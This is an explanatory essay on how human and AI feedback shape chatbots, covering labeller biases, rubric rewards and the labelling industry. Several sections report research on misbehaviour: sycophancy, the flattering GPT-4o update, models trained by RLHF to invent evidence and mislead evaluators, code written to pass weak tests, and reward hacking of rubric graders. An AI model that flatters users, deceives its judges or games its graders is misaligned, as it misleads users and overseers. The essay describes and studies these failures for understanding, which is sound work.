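In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,023 five-minute games played by students and paid participants. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the person.

| System | With persona prompt | Without persona prompt |
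|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

The persona prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the model still had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. GPT-4.5 had the same training in both cases, so the persona prompt accounts for the jump from 36% to 73%. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than a program that had never had human feedback, even though GPT-4o had been trained with it.

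Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five. An earlier test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), also used a slightly changed version of a prompt that had done best in a previous study. Human feedback may still have helped indirectly, because it trains models to follow instructions, including instructions to play a role. Neither test included a base model, so neither could measure how much the feedback helped.

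Some habits that labellers reward can give a chatbot away in a Turing test. Judges were more often right when they based their verdict on a witness not knowing something an AI should know. To pass as human, a model has to hide knowledge that labellers would normally score it highly for sharing.

### Longer answers

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much training exaggerates this preference. In one dataset they used, WebGPT, labellers made about 19,600 comparisons between detailed answers to questions and chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on these choices raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

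The formula that links choices to scores shows how such a small preference can grow. If a reward model learned only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, it would score them higher by:

ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23

Singhal and colleagues set β, the strength of the drift penalty, to 0.04. With that setting, ideal training would multiply the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.229 / 0.04), or about 300. Real training stops well short of this, but each step pushes in the same direction.

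The reward model also relied on length more than the labellers had. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72. It predicted labellers' choices 61.5% of the time, only about six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. Most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where labellers had preferred the shorter answer.

To see what else the language model had learned, the team compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on a second dataset, which used AI-generated preferences, and 53% on a third, based on users' votes on technical questions.

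The team then replaced the reward model, which had learned from thousands of human judgements, with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, almost matching the 58% after normal training. AI judges may favour length, though, and longer answers can be more informative.

### Confident answers with hidden errors

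In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's tone affects how many mistakes people notice. They told models to write cautiously or assertively and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked each answer for errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

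| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them, even though they were told to look facts up. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked relatively few answers in each tone, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the small sample alone probably doesn't explain why the crowdworkers' figures and the researchers' move in opposite directions.

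Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to favour assertiveness. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human comparisons, sounded more assertive than the other models tested. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the models differed in other ways too.

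### Sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user claimed to like it. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Some assistants could correctly name John Donne as the author of a poem but discussed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user had said it was hers.

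The team then looked for the cause in 15,000 of the comparisons that workers had made for Anthropic's first assistant. GPT-4 tagged each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. Being more truthful also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points, but as the length results show, training can turn a preference of that size into a consistent pattern in a chatbot's replies.

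*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. Those versions included models at the supervised fine-tuning stage, so preference comparisons are probably not the only cause. Base models also have little training in conversation, which may partly explain why they rarely give in.

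It is less clear how much of this users would recognise as flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) and found that it doesn't test how people perceive the answers. Changing an answer after an objection may look like flattery to one user and open-mindedness to another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy involved feedback from ordinary users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

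On 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results looked good in a trial with users and in its standard tests, which did not measure sycophancy.

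Unlike paid labellers, users who give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up have no instructions or reviewer. They rate an answer only if they feel like it, usually without seeing an alternative. The answer may be about their own plans or writing, which gives them more reason to enjoy flattery than a paid labeller comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

The difference is smaller when labellers hold the conversations themselves. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in data from Anthropic's early workers, who held their own conversations. OpenAI's explanation shows that user ratings probably made the problem worse, but it doesn't show that paid labels would have prevented it.

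### Convincing people of wrong answers

Length and tone might be harmless if labellers still caught important mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether they do in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, they had ten minutes to judge a program the model had written, and they could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had been through reinforcement learning.

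| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. When the reward was based on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41%, and did worse than chance overall. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence or pick it selectively, and to make consistent but false arguments. It had learned which arguments scored well, and some of the best-scoring ones were misleading, although nobody had rewarded it for deceiving people.

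In the programming task, the reward came from software that imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests. The trained model produced programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code was more difficult to read.

The models were small, with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, and the time limits were tight. Evaluators with an hour for each passage would presumably have caught more. But labellers who are paid by the task also have a reason to hurry.

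### Loss of variety

Ask a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times, and it may tell the same one each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this partly to labellers' taste for familiar text. People tend to find familiar wording easier to read and therefore better. The team assumed that an answer's score contains a bonus for being predictable:

score = quality + α × ln(probability under the original model)

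Here α (alpha) is the strength of the taste for familiar text. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score / β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Substituting the score gives:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If several answers are equally good, the last term is the same for all of them, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3, so training cubes each probability before rescaling.

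| Equally good jokes | Original probability | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 60% | 89% |
| Joke B | 30% | 11% |
| Joke C | 10% | 0.4% |

To check that raters have this taste, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, and the estimated α was clearly above zero with either of two base models. But predictable text might also be clearer, and matching on correctness doesn't rule this out.

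*Verbalized Sampling* also offers a remedy that needs no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. But a retest in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse, so most of the gain apparently comes from asking for a list. On one set of simple questions with up to 100 answers each, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage when asked only for many answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

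Models from different companies do not all write in the same style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews written by six models formed distinct clusters. But Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that people who use these tools come to write more alike. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the tools made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

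### Did "delve" come from African labellers?

After ChatGPT's release, some words became much more common in scientific writing. In medical abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that the models had picked up the English of their labellers. AI companies hired cheap labour in Africa, he wrote, and "delve" was more common in varieties such as Nigerian English.

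In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward searched samples of English from different countries for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one country's English. This is weak evidence against Hern's idea, because most of the samples contained only about a million words. If "delve" were as common in them as it was in medical abstracts before ChatGPT, a sample of that size would contain it once at most.

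There is also little evidence that Africans did much of the relevant labelling. The Kenyan workers at Sama did not write or rank chatbot answers. Among the InstructGPT labellers who gave their nationality, only one was African, a Zimbabwean. OpenAI hasn't said who ranked answers for ChatGPT, so Africans could have done more of that work.

To test whether labellers prefer such words, Juzek and Ward first asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without them, and found no clear preference. Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

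A larger experiment gave a different result. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how a base version of Llama and its instruction-trained counterpart continued thousands of medical abstracts. The trained version used "underscore" 29 times as often and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. Juzek and Ward then generated pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of the words the trained version favoured and one with few. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious examples.

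Researchers recruited 400 people from countries where labelling companies often hire, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in South-East Asia. After discarding nearly half the participants for failing attention checks, rushing or stopping early, they had 4,039 choices between abstracts. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

With a β of 0.04, ideal training would turn this slight preference into an 11-fold increase in the odds. Human feedback is therefore a plausible cause of word overuse. The experiment doesn't show that African English is responsible, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward suggest that anyone skimming unfamiliar text might take such words as a sign of quality.

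Researchers have blamed human feedback for other habits with weaker evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' tendency to deny one thing in order to assert another, and says labellers' rankings are probably the decisive cause. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because it doesn't compare models from before and after training on human feedback.

### How well the remedies work

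Length is the easiest of these biases to correct in an evaluation, because anyone can measure it. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, their summariser's win rate fell by about five percentage points. Such a correction makes the score fairer but doesn't change what the model writes.

Changing the training had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128 by rescaling the reward scores, and AI judges rated the shorter answers about as highly. Subtracting points for length worked less well and stopped the model from learning on two of the three datasets. The team also removed comparisons until longer answers no longer won more often. This made answers to the technical questions much shorter, and the judges rated them higher. On WebGPT, however, it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

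New instructions can also change what raters reward. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers checked each answer for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores reflected the errors more closely than the scores of people who gave only an overall score. But they could only penalise errors they noticed, and crowdworkers missed most of the factual ones.

Sharma and colleagues instead changed the text they gave Anthropic's reward model by adding a request from the user for truthful answers. When they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, this version selected more truthful answers than the original. The change required no new labels, and the result suggests that the reward model had learned something about truth that its usual scores didn't fully reflect.

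Separate scores for truth and style let a developer decide how much each should count. With a single score, labellers decide this implicitly, and Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. Separating the scores fails if the truth score itself depends on tone, as it did when crowdworkers checked the assertive answers. It works better when wrong answers are unlikely to pass the truth check. Wen and colleagues' programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each, and the full set exposed wrong programs that had passed the two easiest. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such tests, so someone with the knowledge and time to check the answer has to score its truth.

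## From general raters to paid professionals, rubrics and AI feedback, 2023 to 2026

As chatbots improved, general labellers had more trouble judging their answers. Meta's labellers rated a growing share of the Llama 2 answers they compared as nearly equal, and evaluators in experiments by Wen and colleagues accepted many wrong answers from models that had learned to win approval. An accountant is more likely than a careful general reader to notice that a clear, polite answer about tax applies last year's rules.

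In *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza (2026) reports that people in the industry began to worry about a plateau around the start of 2025. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because software could check whether code worked. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in fields that have no such test.

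### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a maths problem, it compares the final answer with a stored solution, and for code, it runs tests. People may still write the problems, solutions and tests, but the program can use one solution to grade any number of attempts. Unlike preference comparisons, solutions don't go out of date as the model improves.

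A common way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight or 16, and the software compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that their latest model solves only some of the time.

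A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't distinguish this from good reasoning. Most professional work, such as a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, has no answer key.

### Simulated workplaces

Developers also train models in simulated environments, where a model can take actions and see the results. Palazzolo reports in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that developers are teaching models to use Salesforce's customer database, Zendesk's customer support software and Cerner's health records. If a model deletes a patient's file in a simulation, nobody is harmed, and the developer can reset the software and let the model try again.

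A program can check some of the results, such as whether a customer's refund was the right amount and went to the right account, but it can't check whether a report to the board is any good.

Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, asks teams of professionals to invent whole workplaces, which it calls "world-building". According to Dzieza, a team of consultants, bankers or lawyers gets its own email accounts, calendars and chat. The team acts out a company project, such as deciding whether a fictional mining company should enter the data-centre business, and produces a hundred or more documents. One worker spent several 16-hour days on this. Another team then looks for tasks that a model fails in this setting, and writes ideal answers and grading criteria for them. Workers saw references to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be hundreds of these worlds.

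### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading one particular answer. Suppose a bakery rents a shop on a five-year lease. It can leave after three years, on 30 September, if it gives six months' written notice and owes no rent. It is now 20 March, and the bakery's owner has withheld £400 of rent because the roof leaks. The owner asks a chatbot how to leave in September, and a lawyer writes a rubric for the reply.

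| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 30 March as the deadline for notice | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that the unpaid £400 could cancel the right to leave | 3 | Yes | No |
| Says that the notice must be in writing | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what a break clause is | 1 | No | Yes |
| Recommends keeping proof of delivery | 1 | No | Yes |
| Suggests consulting a solicitor | 1 | No | Yes |
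| Total | 10 | 7 | 7 |

A grading model reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is then:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points

Both answers score 0.7. But answer A gives the owner all the essential information in two sentences, while following answer B could leave the owner stuck with the shop for two more years.

Answer B could gain its last three points without improving, by adding "make sure you have met your obligations under the lease". A lenient grader might accept this as the warning about the £400, raising the score to 10 out of 10, but the owner would still not know to pay. Answer A could gain two points by explaining break clauses and suggesting a solicitor, though neither is much help to someone with ten days left.

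### Early results

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this kind of training on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They used about 20,000 prompts in each field and had OpenAI's models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Another model then graded 16 answers to every prompt. One pass through the medical prompts produced about 320,000 answers, which would take a person more than 5,000 hours to grade at a minute each.

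The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and the software added up the points. In the other, which worked slightly better, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with ratings from a grader that had no rubric, the single rating produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

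A further experiment compared sources of guidance, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the team had kept out of training.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
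| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human rubrics did no better than rubrics written by a model that had been given a good answer. Much of an expert's contribution may therefore be knowing the right answer, which a model can then break down into criteria. But *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written medical rubrics captured some of the general intent of human ones and missed their finer clinical detail.

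GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the improvement could come from learning to produce answers that this grader scores highly.

### Higher scores, worse answers

A later team at Scale AI used separate graders for training and evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, and had three leading models from different companies judge the results. They looked at criteria that the training grader newly marked as met. With the weak grader, the share of these that all three judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

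The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistakes. Some accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, some gave credit for a claim the answer only seemed to imply, and others accepted anything on the right topic, as the lenient grader did with the advice about obligations under the lease.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. The team asked the three judges to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

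Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics as a likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material only 8.6%. It is much easier to list useful facts than every way an answer could be misleading. Most of these rubrics were not written by physicians, though. On HealthBench, criteria about avoiding something carried 22.5% of the weight.

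*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal in medical advice. Training a small model on rubrics raised its score on detailed HealthBench rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote four times as much. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

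Cutting the answers by 42% brought no improvement, so length alone was not the cause. The paper blames the scoring method, which adds up points. A correct decision about whether someone needs urgent care can earn the same number of points as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. To test this explanation, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

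Their remedy is to group related criteria and give no points for a group unless the answer meets every criterion in it. In the lease example, the lawyer could combine the deadline, the £400 and the written notice into one group worth seven points. Answer A would keep its 7, and answer B would drop to 3. The full method also cancels a group's points if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and kept the gains on the detailed rubrics. A model did all the grading, so the figures don't measure how clinicians would have rated the answers.

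Graders can also give high marks to empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". A developer can look for such problems by having a stronger grader from another family of models mark the same answers, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did every 20 training steps. If the training grader's scores rise and the other grader's don't, the model is probably learning to get high marks from the training grader without giving better answers.

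Rubrics can still be useful when a program can check some of the answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### AI feedback and the work left for people

Researchers call a model's judgments of another model's answers AI feedback. Anthropic introduced the best-known early method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. Anthropic's first assistant had relied on workers to pick out harmful replies. For Constitutional AI, the company wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them.

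The training had two stages. In the first, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons about harm in the reward model's training data, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

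Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every request, while a rubric covers only one. The difference matters for specialist questions. When Gunjal and colleagues graded every answer against one generic list, with items such as "response is concise", the model did worse than with a separate rubric for each prompt. General principles are better suited to a chatbot's overall conduct, and Anthropic still trains its Claude models on a written constitution. The version it published in January 2026 explains the reasons for its principles instead of only listing them.

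People still have to write the principles, supply the expert knowledge in the rubrics and check the graders. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader from the same family as the training grader passed answers that a second grader failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training. After training, it did so on nearly half. A grader that looks reliable at the start can therefore become less reliable as the model learns what the grader will accept.

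Another job is to find requests that the model can't handle, which workers call "stumpers". This is hard because models fail in odd places. Dzieza notes that a model may solve advanced physics questions and then tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week for questions the model couldn't answer. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to manage one a week.

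### Hiring and pay

Mercor began as a site that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. It switched to training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals, and says about 30,000 now work on its platform each week. Scale AI, which runs Outlier, claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, started directing job seekers to AI training in 2025.

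Besides lawyers, finance professionals and programmers, the listings seek chefs, private investigators, police sergeants and an expert in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) mentions a Mercor posting for a physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

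One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, whom he calls Katya, had lost work in content marketing to AI. She applied to Mercor through a recruiter and had an on-camera interview with an AI called Melvin, which included specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, subject to a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed checklists, and each task took several hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Katya enjoyed the work and said it was like having a real job.

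Pay is far higher than it was on Remotasks, though it varies widely. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) cites a Mercor listing for financial advisers at $90 to $150 an hour. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer recalls reading in a Facebook group that Mercor paid writers $150 an hour and that it was "easy money". The recruiter Katya used promised copywriters at least $45, and a project tagging Instagram videos for Meta paid $21.

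The top rates are a poor guide to what most people earn. Mercor paid more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day in July 2026, according to a New York Times report that Human Resources Director cites. That averages roughly $130 each a day, less than one hour's pay at $150. The average doesn't show how many hours people worked, but few can have earned $100 an hour full time.

General rating has continued alongside the specialist work. GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, employed people to rate answers from Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search summaries. One rater told the Guardian in 2025 that the time allowed for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words had fallen from 30 minutes to 15.

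### Projects that end overnight

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. A third project was nearly identical to the first, but it paid $8 an hour less and required her to also stump the model in the same amount of time. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said that demands rose and pay fell as projects went on.

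About 5,000 people were working on the Instagram project when Mercor ended it in early November 2025, after telling them it would last until the end of the year. It then invited them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. On DataAnnotation, Surge's platform, workers may learn that they have lost their job only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

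The instability starts with the customers. A developer that finds its model weak at chemistry orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. After the first batch, work stops while the developer tests whether the data helped. The developer may then want a slightly different kind of data, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's original price no longer covers the work, so it cuts pay or pushes workers to hurry. Only about half a dozen companies buy in bulk, so vendors have little power to refuse such changes.

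Vendors could still give more notice or pay people to wait. They have little reason to, because contractors cost them nothing between projects and a surplus of qualified people gets each batch done faster. Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers, who may not be typical. Some had done well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

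### Teaching a model one's own profession

Many of these professionals know they may be helping to replace themselves. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, joked to friends about training AI to take her job someday. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a fellow worker, "I'm being handed a shovel and told to dig my own grave." Others say they have already lost their work to AI. Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, found out the company was using ChatGPT instead. AI training became his only income, and he knows award-winning producers and directors who do it without telling anyone.

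Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. She said the model learned from her corrections within about a week and no longer needed them. She began to feel that she was making it "more of a monster", and left for a job in sales.

Her account shows how quickly AI developers can stop needing a particular kind of correction, but it doesn't show that a model can do a speech pathologist's job. The linguist's project ended in a similar way, and he had been without work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him. By then he saw openings only for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers.

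The economist Daron Acemoglu compares these workers to weavers, who controlled their own time until machines pushed them into factories with longer hours and lower pay. He thinks the workers may need something like a union to stop companies from playing them off against each other. Mimi, a screenwriter who works for Mercor, is more worried about working conditions than about AI.

### Engineers as labellers at Meta

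In 2026 Meta assigned some of its own engineers to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they worked in a unit of 6,500 people that staff had nicknamed "the gulag". That figure covers the whole unit, so it doesn't show how many engineers were labelling. In June an employee interrupted a livestream open to thousands of staff to insult an executive, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

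The assignment shows how far labelling has moved from the microtasks of Mechanical Turk. Engineers are expensive labellers, but they can judge difficult code, and a company that uses its own staff doesn't have to show its data to a vendor. Their anger suggests that labelling still has low status, even among well-paid people with secure jobs.

### Vendors as examiners

Vendors have also begun making benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The work is similar to making training data, because a prompt with a rubric can be used either to train a model or to test it. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on others.

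Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Experts in many subjects wrote difficult questions with answers that a program could check, and the organisers removed those that leading models could already answer. This screening made low scores inevitable at first, so they were weak evidence of how well the models knew the subjects in general.

Mercor makes its own benchmarks, called APEX, and has tried to measure how much of the economy benchmarks cover. *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts from a US government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A model matched the prompts in 29 benchmarks to these tasks, and a task counted as covered if it had at least five matching prompts. About 5% of the tasks, or 924, met that threshold. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

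Some of the gap comes from how Mercor chose the benchmarks. It left out tests that leading models have already mastered and limited the number in each field. It also acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look lower. Mercor has a commercial interest in finding gaps, since it sells the professional work that would fill them. But the map's general pattern is probably right. The benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Within law, they cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect these jobs about as much as it affects lawyers'.

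## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the problem of confidential data, 2025 to 2026

The few companies that buy training data in bulk compete with each other but often use the same vendors. In 2024 Scale AI was working for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, and each had to trust Scale to keep its work secret from the others. In June 2025 Meta bought almost half of Scale.

### What a vendor learns about its customers

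Suppose a developer wants its next chatbot to be good at checking contracts. To get preference comparisons, it has to show labellers pairs of answers from a model it hasn't released. It also sends them instructions that explain what makes one answer better than another. If it orders "stumpers", the finished batch is a list of the model's weaknesses. A competitor who saw all this would know what the developer was planning, roughly how good the model was and where it failed.

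Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products, according to *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report republished by the Sri Lankan outlet Ada Derana. Five people told Reuters that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research priorities and plans.

A competitor could also train on leaked labels, especially solved maths problems and rubrics written by lawyers, which stay useful longer than comparisons between old answers. Such work is expensive to replace, since a single specialist annotation could cost as much as $100 by 2025. The move from general rating to expert-written tasks has probably made leaks more damaging.

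Some of the confidential data belongs to chatbot users. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta had hired them through two platforms, Scale's Outlier and Alignerr. They said users' messages included real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

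### Meta's 49%

Meta announced the deal on 12 June 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025), which implies a value of $29.2 billion for the whole company, about twice its valuation when investors bought shares a year earlier. Meta's shares carry no votes (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025).

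Alexandr Wang left Scale to lead Meta's work on "superintelligence", and Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang stayed on Scale's board and told staff that a few of them would join him at Meta. Scale had about 1,500 employees at the time.

Axios compared the deal to Microsoft's with Inflection and Google's with Character.AI. In each, a large company hired a start-up's leading people and left the rest of the business running. Meta had reason to want new leadership because its Llama 4 models had disappointed in April.

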